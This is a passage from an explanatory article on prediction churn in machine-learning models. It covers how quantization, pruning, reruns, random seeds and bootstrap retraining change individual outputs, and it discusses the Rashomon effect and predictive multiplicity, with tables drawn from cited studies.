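| Original's probabilities | Copy's probabilities | Total variation | KL divergence | First choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
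| 50%, 40%, 10% | 40%, 50%, 10% | 0.10 | 0.022 | changes |
| 90%, 5%, 5% | 80%, 10%, 10% | 0.10 | 0.037 | stays the same |

Neither measure determines whether a particular answer changes. In the table, total variation is the same in both rows, and KL divergence is larger in the row where the answer stays the same. The relationship is much closer over many inputs. When Dutta and colleagues ranked their quantized models by KL divergence and by flip rate on MMLU, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.98.

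Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured the relationship on 802 altered copies of 19 models. The alterations included rounding, pruning, removing layers and adding random noise to the weights. Felicio ran each copy and its original on the same text and recorded, at every position, both sets of probabilities and whether the most probable next token differed. The paper calls the share of positions where it differed the flip rate, which is the same measure as churn.

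Churn was close to the average total variation. Their ratio had a median of 1.05 and lay between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. A total variation of 0.04 therefore means that roughly 4% of the model's next-token choices have changed.

Churn grows approximately with the square root of KL divergence. A copy with a quarter of the KL divergence has about half the churn, so the drop in KL divergence overstates how much the model's outputs improve. The churn at a given KL divergence also varies by a factor of four between models and texts. For example, a KL divergence of 0.04 corresponds to churn of about 3% in one of Felicio's settings and 11% in another.

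This makes KL divergence risky for comparing figures from separate reports. Felicio took pairs of copies whose churn differed by at least 10% and checked which copy was closer to its original under each measure. For copies of the same model on the same text, KL divergence gave the wrong order in 0.2% of pairs. Across different models and texts, it gave the wrong order in 10.8% of pairs, compared with 1.3% for total variation.

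### Deriving churn from margins

The square root follows from how margins and KL divergence respond to a small shift. Felicio measures the margin as the difference between the log-probabilities of the two leading tokens. When compression moves this margin by some amount, only positions whose margin was smaller than that amount can change, and only if the shift goes towards the tie. About half of all shifts do. If ρ is the density of margins near zero, meaning the share of positions per unit of margin, then

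churn ≈ ρ × average size of the shift ÷ 2

Suppose 2% of positions have a margin below 0.1, which gives a density of 0.2. An average shift of 0.1 would then change about 1% of the choices, and doubling the shift would double that percentage.

KL divergence, however, roughly quadruples when the shift doubles. If the original gives two options 50% each and the copy gives them 55% and 45%, KL divergence is 0.005. If the copy gives them 60% and 40%, it is 0.020. Total variation only doubles, from 0.05 to 0.10, which is why it tracks churn.

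The ratio of churn to total variation is near 1 because real text differs from a simple case, in which the two are equal, in two ways that largely offset each other. In the simple case, only two tokens compete at each position and margins are evenly spread. A small shift moves a lot of probability where the tokens are almost tied and very little where one is far ahead, and the average amount moved equals the share of positions where the first choice changes. In real text, other tokens also gain and lose probability, which adds to total variation without changing the first choice. Narrow margins are also more common than wide ones, which adds to churn.

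The derivation assumes that shifts are small, equally likely in either direction and unrelated to the margin. Felicio found that 50.4% of shifts near a tie were towards the tie, and the formula's predictions were within about 10% of the measured churn on each kind of text. The formula fails under extreme compression. With 2-bit weights, 94% to 100% of the choices changed. The ratio to total variation is more robust but not constant, and it fell to 0.91 for one model writing code.

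Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, found a case in which total variation did not predict churn. They compressed a model with 421 million weights that reads a text and a question and picks one of several named options. When they rounded its weights, churn was 0.92 times the total variation, close to Felicio's figure. When they deleted whole layers, the typical ratio was 0.07. Deleting seven of the 28 layers cut the model's average confidence from 92% to 35% but changed only 1% of its decisions, because the probabilities flattened while the order of the options stayed the same. Deletion does not always have this effect, since Felicio's copies included some with layers removed and still had ratios near 1.

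Khan and Tiwari also tested an explanation from Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026), whose *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them* proposes that quantization shrinks margins roughly in proportion:

new margin ≈ *c* × old margin + *b*

with *c* usually below 1. Khan and Tiwari summarize the paper as predicting flip rates for 16 language models from this line. Shrinking cannot change an answer by itself, because a positive margin multiplied by a positive number is still positive. It leaves less room for noise. If a margin of 0.4 shrinks to 0.2, a shift of 0.3 that would have been harmless now changes the answer.

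Khan and Tiwari saw almost no shrinkage from rounding. At every precision from 8 bits down to 3, *c* was between 0.95 and 1.01. The offset *b* fell from −0.02 to −1.23, and the scatter around the line grew, but the line still predicted the share of changed decisions on new items to within 1.3 percentage points. Shewale and colleagues found shrinking margins in their reward models, but allowing for the shrinkage did not improve their predictions of which decisions would change. Deleting eight layers from Khan and Tiwari's model caused much more shrinkage, with *c* at 0.11, and the line failed there, predicting that 11.6% of decisions would change when 2.4% did.

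The negative offset in Khan and Tiwari's line can be consistent with Felicio's finding that shifts go equally in both directions, because the two measurements cover different inputs. Felicio looked only at positions near a tie, while most of Khan and Tiwari's items had wide margins, where a moderate drop doesn't change the decision. Khan and Tiwari's results still agree with the other studies on which answers are at risk. For every kind of compression they tried, the original model's margin predicted which decisions changed much better than chance.

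None of these formulas can predict accuracy, because they count changed answers without regard to whether the changes help. Felicio reports that two methods of pruning Gemma-3-4B produced the same KL divergence on GSM8K and nearly the same churn, but one lowered accuracy by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8. The first must have changed many more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right, so low churn alone does not guarantee that gains and losses will balance.

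### Which inputs change

Compression changes a model's outputs more on some inputs than on others. In 2019, Hooker, Courville and colleagues reported in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* that compressed networks with matching overall accuracy differed from their originals on a narrow subset of examples.

Switching to a different compression method may not prevent errors on those examples. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, compared 50 pairs of 3-bit and 4-bit methods on models with 7 to 70 billion weights. The errors from two methods on the same web text had an average correlation of 0.82. The mistakes that compression adds are also mostly of familiar kinds. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) examines quantized models that call software tools and classes only 0.18% of their failures as new. The margin explanation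 predicts this, since compression promotes an option that the original already ranked close to the top.

In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) applied 11 compression methods to three models with 8 to 9 billion weights. On PopQA, a set of factual questions grouped by how well known their subjects are, even mild compression broke 22% to 35% of the answers that the original had right. The losses were smallest for the least-known subjects, although one might expect rare facts to suffer most. When the researchers removed 5% of one model's layers, it lost 19% of its correct answers about the least-known subjects and 38% to 40% of those about better-known ones. The compressed models were still most accurate on famous subjects, because the originals had been much more accurate on them. The pattern did not fully hold on a second set of questions, so it may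 partly reflect how PopQA is built.

A user could not easily identify the newly wrong answers by looking for low confidence. After adjusting confidence to match how often each model was right, Wu and colleagues found that median confidence on these answers was 0.4 to 0.6 under mild and moderate compression, similar to what a model might report on a question it has an even chance of getting right.

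Measures of social bias can hide changes in the same way as accuracy. WinoBias tests whether a model links pronouns to occupations according to gender stereotypes. A 3-bit copy in the same study became about 6 points more stereotyped on sentences about men and 4 points less on sentences about women, while its overall score hardly changed. Some single occupations changed far more. Pruning made one model 53 points less stereotyped about secretaries and only 2 points less overall, although the confidence interval for secretaries ran from 14 to 78 points.

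Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) found the same cancellation across 50 quantized models and 13 sets of bias questions. Up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased with no change in the overall score. Responses were 3 to 11 times as likely to switch when the original model was uncertain as when it was confident.

### Whether balanced flips do any harm

Dutta and colleagues argue that flips can do harm even when the score is unchanged, if the model's real task differs from the benchmark. They see this especially in writing free text, where a benchmark of short answers may miss a decline in quality. Otherwise, a developer might reasonably call the flips harmless, because the copy gets as many answers right as before and the ones it changed were mostly close calls.

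Their evidence comes from MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations. The language model GPT-4 graded the replies on a scale of ten. The original Llama2-70b scored 7.43, and all six of its quantized copies scored lower:

| Copy of Llama2-70b | Flip rate on MMLU | MT-Bench score | Change from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ, 8-bit weights | 0.3% | 7.23 | −0.21 |
| Bitsandbytes, 8-bit | 3.3% | 7.06 | −0.37 |
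| SmoothQuant, 8-bit | 3.7% | 7.00 | −0.43 |
| AWQ, 4-bit weights | 4.1% | 6.94 | −0.49 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit weights | 4.3% | 6.80 | −0.63 |
| Bitsandbytes, 4-bit | 5.7% | 7.02 | −0.41 |

Copies with more flips generally did worse. But the first copy lost 0.21 points with almost no flips, so a difference of that size may be only noise in the grading or an unusually good run by the original. Smaller models don't show the pattern. The two copies of Llama2-13b with the most flips scored about 0.3 points higher than their original. Dutta and colleagues attribute gains like these to noise in GPT-4's grading, and noise that large could also explain much of the loss in the table.

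The researchers also read the replies, an evaluation they call subjective. They describe ten of about 30 questions with similar problems, and the copies of Llama2-70b mostly did worse on those ten. One example shows how hard the replies are to grade. Asked what happens when a satellite in a circular orbit slows down, only the original answered that the radius and the period both increase, and the researchers marked both its answer and its explanation correct. But in the explanation, the satellite rises while its potential energy stays constant, which is impossible. The free-text results suggest that quantization made the largest models somewhat worse, but they don't establish that flips on a benchmark can measure the size of the decline.

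Shewale and colleagues offer cleaner evidence, because a program can check answers to math problems. They used reward models to choose the best of 64 candidate solutions. Depending on the model and the 4-bit method, quantization changed the chosen solution on 15% to 66% of problems but changed the final answer on only 3% to 10%. Most of the changes swapped one solution for another that reached the same answer, which supports the view that many flips are harmless.

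Gains and losses did not cancel on a harder test. The researchers built 1,260 problems, each with one correct solution and three wrong but persuasive ones. In one family of models, a 4-bit method made 146 choices worse and 54 better. In a second family, a different 4-bit method made more choices better than worse. Gains and losses that cancel on a benchmark may therefore not cancel on a different mix of inputs.

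## How often a model disagrees with a rerun or retrained copy of itself

The churn between an original model and its replacement is hard to judge without knowing the noise floor, which is the churn that appears when nobody meant to change anything. If running the same model twice changes 1% of its answers, a compressed copy with 1% churn may differ from the original no more than a rerun would.

The baseline for judging how much a replacement disagrees with the original depends on how the replacement was made. Compression starts from fixed weights, so a compressed model should be compared with another run of those weights, which usually changes fewer than 1% of answers. Retraining produces new weights, so a retrained model should be compared with a second training run that uses a different random seed or a different sample of data, which often changes more than 10% of answers.

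### Running the same weights again

A model with fixed weights can give different outputs for the same input because computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions affects the total. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gives 1,000, because each 4 is lost in rounding. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,010. In a neural network, the order depends on the chip, the software that runs the model (the engine), the routine it uses for each calculation (the kernel), and how many inputs it processes together (the batch size). The resulting shifts are small and mostly change answers whose top two options are nearly tied.

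Blagojevich and Sunderland measured these effects on two Cloudflare models, with 9 and 27 billion weights, that pick one option from a fixed list. Their test used 2,400 decisions from twelve public tasks, such as identifying which of 77 requests a bank customer is making.

| What changed | Changed decisions, 9B model | Changed decisions, 27B model |
|---|---|---|
| Restart of llama.cpp (an engine), 16-bit weights | 0 | 0 |
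| Restart of vLLM (another engine), 16-bit weights | 0 | 4 |
| Restart of vLLM, 8-bit copy | 5 | 0 |
| Restart of vLLM, 4-bit copy | 20 | 22 |
| Different engine | 6 to 8 | 13 to 16 |
| Batch of 8 instead of 1 | 8 | 15 |
| Different kernel | 10 | 14 |
| Quantization to 8 bits (llama.cpp / vLLM) | 21 / 51 | 25 / 39 |
| Quantization to 4 bits (llama.cpp / vLLM) | 139 / 139 | 84 / 136 |

Changes other than quantization affected at most 22 decisions (0.92%), while 4-bit quantization changed 3.5% to 5.8%. Whether 8-bit quantization had an effect depends on the baseline used for noise. The 8-bit llama.cpp copy of the 9B model changed 21 decisions, which looks like noise compared with the 20 that changed after restarting a 4-bit copy in vLLM. But restarting the 16-bit model in llama.cpp changed none, so by that baseline the 21 changes are an effect of quantization.

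One rerun may not be enough to measure how often a model disagrees with itself. When Blagojevich and Sunderland ran the 4-bit copy of the 27B model a third time, the third run differed from the second on 4 decisions and from the first on 22. They could not establish why. The first run had to compile its program from scratch and processed longer files, and either difference might have contributed.

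A developer also cannot find the effect of quantization by subtracting the floor from the total. One 8-bit copy of the 9B model differed from the 16-bit model on 51 decisions in the same engine, but on only 47 when the engine also changed, because some of the changes cancelled out. The researchers recommend running both versions in one engine, restarting the copy more than once, and reporting the effect as a multiple of the floor. They treat churn from quantization as a tradeoff for using less memory, and churn from a restart as a defect to fix.

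In the largest test, of 31,275 questions, the 27B model's 4-bit copy made 436 new errors and corrected 430 old ones. It also replaced 134 wrong answers with different wrong ones, for a total of 1,000 changed answers. Switching engines alone changed about 155, so that kind of noise could account for only a small part of the total. These figures come from one type of chip and one family of models, and the amount of noise may differ on other hardware.

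A much higher baseline rate of disagreement can point to a bug. In *Same Text, Different Prediction*, Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) trained 180 small text classifiers and ran them under different settings. Identical settings reproduced every score exactly. Changing the batch size changed no labels at 32-bit precision, but at 16-bit precision it sometimes moved more than half of the probability from one class to another.

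Padding had a larger effect. Texts in a batch must have the same length, so the software adds blank tokens to the shorter ones. In classifiers built on GPT-2, an early language model, changing the amount of padding changed about one label in five. The padding came before the text and pushed every real word to a later position. These models use position as part of the input, so the same text became a different input. Numbering only the real words removed the effect.

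### Drawing answers at random

Language models often choose each token at random according to its probability, so the same question can get different answers. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model always takes the most probable token. Cacioli (*Beyond the Mean*, 2026) asked four models with 7 to 8 billion weights the same 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times each at a temperature of 0.7. Llama 3 got 524 questions right every time and 906 wrong every time. It got the other 570, more than a quarter of the test, right on some runs and wrong on others.

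Cacioli does not report the flip rate between two single runs of one model, but the paper's intraclass correlation gives a good estimate. This statistic measures how consistently a model succeeds or fails on each question, and here it works like kappa. For Llama 3 it was 0.78, and the model's accuracy was 37%, so

flip rate ≈ (1 − 0.78) × 2 × 0.37 × 0.63 ≈ 10%

The same calculation gives 13% for Llama 3.1, 5% for Qwen 2.5 and 2% for Qwen 3. If an evaluator drew one random answer per question from Llama 3 and one from an exact duplicate, about 200 of the 2,000 outcomes would differ.

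### Retraining with a new seed

In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers ten times on each of five image datasets, changing only the random choices between runs.

| Image collection | Accuracy | Error rate | Churn between two runs | Right answers lost, out of all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.0% | 6.0% | 5.7% | 2.5% |
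| SVHN | 87.2% | 12.8% | 14.3% | 5.1% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 24.0% | 15.2% | 4.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.3% | 26.7% | 26.8% | 8.4% |
| iNaturalist | 61.0% | 39.0% | 27.0% | 5.8% |

The last column multiplies each accuracy by the churn that the researchers measured among correctly classified images, which gives the share of all images whose answer goes from right to wrong. This share is less than half of the total churn because two runs often give different wrong answers. On ImageNet, replacing a network with another run of the same recipe would change 15.2% of the answers, and 4.5% of all answers would go from right to wrong.

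A compressed copy can disagree with its original much less often than a retrained model does. The 4-bit copies that Blagojevich and Sunderland tested changed at most 5.8% of decisions, although their models and tasks were very different from these.

Bhojanapalli and colleagues also controlled the sources of randomness separately, using a smaller network on CIFAR-10. With nothing fixed, churn was about 8%. Fixing the starting weights reduced it to 5.7%, while fixing the order of training examples made almost no difference. Fixing both brought churn to zero on ordinary processors but only to 3.7% on graphics chips, which developers normally use for training. Rounding differences on those chips are tiny at first but grow because each training step builds on the last, and the weights had visibly diverged within 100 steps.

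Retraining a model with the same seed may not reproduce it. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) describes two ways of training a language model to recognise unsafe prompts. Full training adjusts all of the weights, while LoRA freezes them and trains a small set of additional weights. When the researchers repeated a run of each kind with the same seed, full training reproduced the scores on all 1,709 test inputs exactly, but the second LoRA model gave a different label on 132 of them (7.7%). *AQLoRA* (2026) reports that accuracy varied as much across three runs with one seed as across six runs with different seeds. Its training software did not force the chip to add numbers in a fixed order.

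The effect of the random seed varies greatly by task. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) adapted the language model RoBERTa-large to a range of tasks, using five seeds for each. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, average accuracy was 85% and churn was 5.2%. On COPA, which asks for the likelier cause or effect of an event, accuracy was 73% and churn was 32.4%. Tasks with more training examples tended to have less churn, but the relationship was only moderate.

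Seeds can also change accuracy enough to mislead researchers. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) trains a model with 35 billion weights to reason in Greek. Its accuracy varied more between three seeds than with any change to the data or the training recipe, which overturned five conclusions the researchers had written down. But all three models always reasoned in Greek, so a seed can affect which answers are right without affecting everything a model does.

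Larger models may depend less on the random seed. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured the KL divergence between language models trained from scratch with different seeds. The runs first became more alike, then drifted apart. Late in training, runs of the larger models became more alike again, but runs of the smaller ones never did. Runs agreed more on common words than on rare ones.

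A comparison of two runs also understates how many inputs depend on the seed. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 50 networks for each combination of medical imaging task and network design. The 50 networks started from the same pretrained network and differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. Nearly all of them had statistically indistinguishable accuracies, but they were not unanimous on 1.2% of images in one combination that classified blood cells and 50% in another that classified breast ultrasounds. These figures show the share of patients who could get a different answer if the hospital had used another seed. They are not pairwise churn, because a single differing prediction among the 50 is enough to count an image.

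### Retraining on a new sample of data

Retraining usually changes the data as well. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, estimated the effect on nine two-class chemistry tasks, such as predicting whether a molecule can enter the brain. They had only one training set per task, so they imitated new samples with bootstraps. A bootstrap draws as many examples as the training set contains, putting each one back before the next draw, so some examples appear several times and about 37% don't appear at all. They trained a small network on each of ten bootstraps and compared all 45 pairs of networks.

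| Dataset | Training examples | Average gap in accuracy (points) | Churn | Error rate | Churn ÷ error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DILI | 304 | 4.1 | 16.8% | 27.6% | 0.61 |
| CYP2D6 | 427 | 4.2 | 13.3% | 24.8% | 0.54 |
| Pgp | 780 | 2.0 | 10.3% | 15.8% | 0.65 |
| BACE | 968 | 1.8 | 16.1% | 22.1% | 0.73 |
| TADF | 1,007 | 1.3 | 12.7% | 19.4% | 0.65 |
| MOF-thermal | 1,251 | 1.5 | 21.8% | 28.2% | 0.77 |
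| BBB-Martins | 1,300 | 1.7 | 8.0% | 13.3% | 0.60 |
| BBBP | 1,305 | 1.5 | 8.5% | 16.2% | 0.52 |
| AMES | 4,658 | 1.6 | 15.2% | 22.1% | 0.69 |

Accuracy differed by only 1.3 to 4.2 points on average, but 8.0% to 21.8% of predictions changed. A laboratory that uses the model to decide which molecules to make would therefore choose many different molecules after retraining. More training data did not reliably reduce churn. AMES has fifteen times as many training examples as DILI but almost as much churn. In the most unbalanced datasets, predictions were also less stable for the rarer class. In CYP2D6, churn was 25.1% for the rarer class and 8.2% for the other.

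Bootstraps are an imperfect substitute for new data, and their two main flaws affect disagreement in opposite ways. Any two bootstraps share about 40% of the original examples, so models trained on them probably disagree less than models trained on entirely new samples. But each bootstrap contains only about 63% of the available examples, and training on fewer examples usually makes a model less stable, which increases disagreement.

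Prastalo and Jablonka tested several remedies. Bagging, which trains several networks on different bootstrap samples and averages their predictions, reduced churn on every dataset. With five networks, it cut churn by 40% to 54% without reducing accuracy. Averaging five networks trained on the *same* bootstrap sample with different seeds changed churn by at most 0.6 points on eight of the nine datasets. This removes the effect of the seed, but all five networks still depend on the same sample. Averaging predictions while randomly switching off parts of a network had no consistent benefit, and neither did averaging a network's weights from different stages of training. Both of these methods also leave the sample fixed.

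The test may exaggerate the benefit of bagging. Five bootstrap samples together cover about 99% of the training set, so two bagged models are trained on almost the same examples, while two single models are not. If a laboratory retrained on new results, bagging might help less.

The researchers' own method, twin-bootstrap, trains two networks together on different bootstrap samples, penalises differences between their probabilities, and averages their predictions. It cut churn by a median of 65% and lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points. On BACE, churn fell from 16.1% to 5.7%. The penalty strength chosen for these small networks lowered the accuracy of a pretrained image classifier by 26 points, but a weaker penalty preserved that classifier's accuracy and still reduced its churn.

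### When churn equals the error rate

Churn in these studies tends to rise with the error rate. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found that churn can almost equal the error rate. In their experiments, two runs that each had an error rate of 20% would typically disagree on about 20% of inputs, although up to 40% would be possible. Nakkiran and Bansal had already seen this in models trained on separate data. Jiang and colleagues found that the match roughly holds even when the models share all their data and differ only in the random seed.

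They trained 100 networks of one design on CIFAR-10 in each of four ways:

| What differed between runs | Error rate | Churn |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training data only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Starting weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of examples only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

The explanation depends on calibration, meaning that confidence matches how often a prediction is right. Confidence here is the share of training runs that choose an answer. If 70% of runs choose class A on each input in a group, calibration means that A is correct for 70% of those inputs.

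For example, in a task with two classes, A and B, each run might choose A with probability 0.7 on the inputs in such a group. Two independent runs disagree when one chooses A and the other B, which happens with probability 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 42%. Of these inputs, 70% really are A, and a run gets each of them wrong with probability 0.3. The other 30% are B, and a run gets each of them wrong with probability 0.7, so the error rate is also 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 42%. The two rates are equal at every other level of confidence too, so churn equals the error rate on average over runs.

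If this always held, a developer could estimate accuracy without labels by training a model twice and counting disagreements. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the argument is circular, because checking calibration on new data requires labels, and those labels could be used to measure the error rate directly. They also show that the result follows almost immediately from the definition of calibration, so the proof does not explain why training would produce calibrated models. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory of when calibration holds.

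It is also risky to assume calibration. Kirsch and Gal trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and found that calibration got worse on inputs where the networks disagreed more, and worse again on pictures from a different source. Error still rose almost linearly with disagreement, so the relationship seems real even where calibration does not fully explain it.

Churn often differs widely from the error rate. In the study by Bhojanapalli and colleagues, churn was within 1.5 percentage points of the error rate on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, but about 9 points below it on ImageNet and 12 points below it on iNaturalist. In the chemistry tasks, churn was only 52% to 77% of the error rate. On BACE, for example, churn was 16% and the error rate was 22%.

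When churn is below the error rate, runs agree with each other more often than with the correct labels, so they must share some mistakes. On BACE, two runs are both wrong on an average of 14% of molecules (the error rate minus half the churn). The overlap between bootstraps may contribute, because models trained on the same examples can make the same errors, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Jiang and colleagues' networks shared *all* their training data when only the seed changed, yet their churn was still about 90% of the error rate. Runs can also share mistakes because the description of a molecule leaves out something important or because the label is wrong, and retraining on another sample would not fix either problem.

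### Releasing a new version

A new version of a language model may change the design, the data and the training method. If its answers also vary randomly, some of the differences from the old version's answers will be noise. To separate this noise from real change, Cacioli used the reliable change index from clinical psychology, which helps judge whether a patient has improved by more than a questionnaire's measurement error.

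Each question gets a score for each version, equal to the share of its ten answers that were right. Cacioli estimated the reliability of these scores by repeatedly splitting the ten answers into two sets of five and checking how closely the two sets of scores agreed. Then

standard error = standard deviation of the scores × √(1 − reliability)

index = (new score − old score) ÷ √(old standard error² + new standard error²)

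An index above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as a reliable change. Given the paper's standard errors, a question had to gain or lose at least two correct answers out of ten to meet this threshold.

| Update | Accuracy | Reliably better | Reliably worse | Total changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | 37.0% to 38.6% | 11.0% | 10.3% | 21.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 | 44.9% to 47.7% | 15.3% | 12.7% | 28.0% |

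The net gains in accuracy were therefore small differences between much larger gains and losses. Both models improved overall, but Llama got worse at physics and Qwen got worse at law.

The exact percentages are less certain. For the Llama update, the paper also reports that 321 questions improved and 270 got worse, which would be 30% of the test instead of 21%. The threshold is also too low for questions of medium difficulty, because the index uses one standard error for all questions and most questions came out the same way every time. If both versions had a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, their scores on it would still differ by at least two out of ten about half the time. Counting only shifts of at least four answers out of ten leaves about 15% of the test for Llama and 24% for Qwen, and luck would seldom produce shifts that large.

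Cacioli also compared the results with 1,000 random shufflings of the version labels. Qwen got worse on 254 questions, which did not exceed the 299 that shuffling could produce. If each of Qwen's 560 changed questions had moved in a random direction, about 280 would have got worse, and seldom more than 299. The test therefore seems to check whether more questions changed in one direction than the other, and it cannot show whether the changes are real or noise.

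Most evaluations ask each question once, with the temperature at zero. For the Llama update, Cacioli compared this single-shot scoring with the index on 1,997 questions. Single-shot scoring found 329 flips, of which 83 (25%) were not reliable changes. The abstract describes this figure as 25% of *unchanged* questions, but the 83 flips are only about 5% of those. Single-shot scoring also missed 179 (42%) of the 425 questions that the index counted as changed.

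Whether a missed change matters depends on how people use the model. Suppose a model's randomly sampled answers to a question were correct nine times out of ten and are now correct six times out of ten. At a temperature of zero, the model may still answer correctly every time, so users would notice no change. With random sampling, they would get a wrong answer four times as often as before. Cacioli estimates that three answers per question would be enough to measure such shifts with a reliability of 0.90.

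## The Rashomon effect: many equally accurate models with conflicting predictions

Two training runs produce only two of the many models a developer could have ended up with. Even if those two models agree on a prediction, a third that is just as accurate might disagree. The statistician Leo Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, called the existence of many equally good models the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which four people give different accounts of the same crime.

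Breiman's simplest example is a formula that predicts a number from five of 30 available variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and many of the resulting formulas usually fit the data almost as well as the best one. He gives three whose errors are within 1% of each other, and only one variable appears in more than one of them. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times from different starting weights and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error.

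### The set of good models

The Rashomon set contains every model of a given class that performs almost as well as the best one. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define it by a limit on the loss, measured on the training data:

loss of the model ≤ loss of the best model in the class + tolerance

Suppose the loss is the error rate and the class is all decision trees of a certain size. If the best tree gets 30% of the examples wrong and the tolerance is one percentage point, the set contains every tree of that size with an error rate of up to 31%.

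Models in the set can work differently and still make the same predictions. Semenova and colleagues give the example of a formula that includes both age in years and age in days. A developer can shift weight from one variable to the other in endless ways without changing any prediction.

Even when two models lead to the same decision, the reasons a person receives for it can differ. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, compared several models that predict loan defaults from credit records. They scrambled one variable at a time and measured how much each model's loss rose. Scrambling an external risk score raised the loss by 18% for a large combination of decision trees (72.3% accurate), but by only 1% for a simpler additive model (73.8% accurate). A rejected applicant who asked which factors mattered most would get a different answer depending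 on which model was used.

Breiman was mainly concerned with conflicting explanations. He warned statisticians against drawing conclusions about the world from one well-fitting model when another would lead to different ones. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020) studied conflicting predictions in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*. They use the term predictive multiplicity for cases in which models with nearly equal accuracy make different predictions for the same input.

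### Ambiguity and discrepancy

Marx and colleagues propose two measures that compare the original model with the others in its Rashomon set. Ambiguity is the share of inputs for which at least one of those models gives a different answer from the original. Discrepancy is the largest share of answers that could change if a developer replaced the original with one of those models.

A small example shows how far apart the two can be. Five models answer the same ten yes-or-no questions, and each gets eight right:

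| Model | Questions it gets wrong | Answers that differ from the original's |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 9 and 10 | none |
| A | 1 and 10 | 1 and 9 |
| B | 2 and 10 | 2 and 9 |
| C | 3 and 9 | 3 and 10 |
| D | 4 and 9 | 4 and 10 |

If these are the only good models, discrepancy is 20%, because no switch changes more than two answers. Ambiguity is 60%, because at least one other model would give a different answer to each of questions 1, 2, 3, 4, 9 and 10. A company choosing a replacement would care more about discrepancy, since it can deploy only one model at a time, but ambiguity would matter more to the person who asked question 3, whose answer depends on which model the company picks.

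Ambiguity cannot be lower than discrepancy, because every answer that changes when one model replaces the original also counts as ambiguous. Churn between the original and any model in the set cannot exceed discrepancy. But two replacements can differ more from each other than either does from the original. Models A and C, for example, disagree on four questions.

### Searching the set

*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) points out that listing every model in a Rashomon set is generally intractable. Researchers therefore search for the models relevant to their question. Marx and colleagues do this for linear classifiers, which multiply each of a person's features by a weight, add the results, and predict yes if the total is above zero.

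Their method is integer programming, which finds the best solution to a problem in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. For discrepancy, the unknowns are the weights of a new classifier and, for each person, a variable that is 1 if the new classifier agrees with the original and 0 if it doesn't. The program looks for the weights that minimize the sum of these variables while keeping the error rate within the tolerance.

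The program avoids trying every combination by dividing the possible solutions into groups, calculating a limit on how good any solution in a group could be, and discarding groups that cannot beat the best solution found so far. If it gets through all the groups, the answer is exact. If time runs out first, it still gives a range that must contain the answer.

Measuring ambiguity requires a separate search for each person. The program looks for the most accurate classifier that reverses the original's prediction for that person. If that classifier's error rate is within the tolerance, the person counts as ambiguous.

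Marx and colleagues applied the method to eight US criminal justice datasets, with a tolerance of one percentage point. The classifiers predicted whether a person would be rearrested or fail to appear in court. Ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. On the COMPAS dataset, published by ProPublica, the original classifier misclassified 32.7% of its training examples, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy was 17%. The error rates alone would have allowed a discrepancy of up to 66%, but a linear classifier cannot produce every pattern of errors.

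These figures come from the training data. The replacement that changed the most training predictions also changed 15.1% of the predictions for people in a separate test set, where its error rate was 34.5% and the original's was 33.4%.

An ambiguity of 44% means that the data and the accuracy target do not determine the predictions for 44% of people. The next retraining would not necessarily change that many predictions, because the program searches separately for a model that changes each person's prediction, and ordinary training might never produce such a model. In one case, Marx and colleagues found a classifier with the same error rates as the original that reversed one person's prediction but changed none in the test set.

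Training a batch of models and counting conflicts is easier, but it can miss most of the ambiguity. When Marx and colleagues trained 1,100 classifiers by varying the penalty on large weights, they found an ambiguity of only 10% on COMPAS and a discrepancy of 7%. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) reports results from small batches that varied both the training data and the models' parameters. These came close to the ambiguity found across about two million decision trees, so the variety of the models seems to matter more than their number.

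A second criterion may not settle which model to use. Marx and colleagues looked for the COMPAS classifiers with the smallest gap in accuracy between African Americans and other groups, and 102 were still practically tied. They recommend publishing ambiguity and discrepancy alongside the error rate, so that the people affected can contest their predictions. Another response, described in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026), is to find the regions where two models disagree substantially and move their predictions closer together there.

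### Conflicting risk estimates

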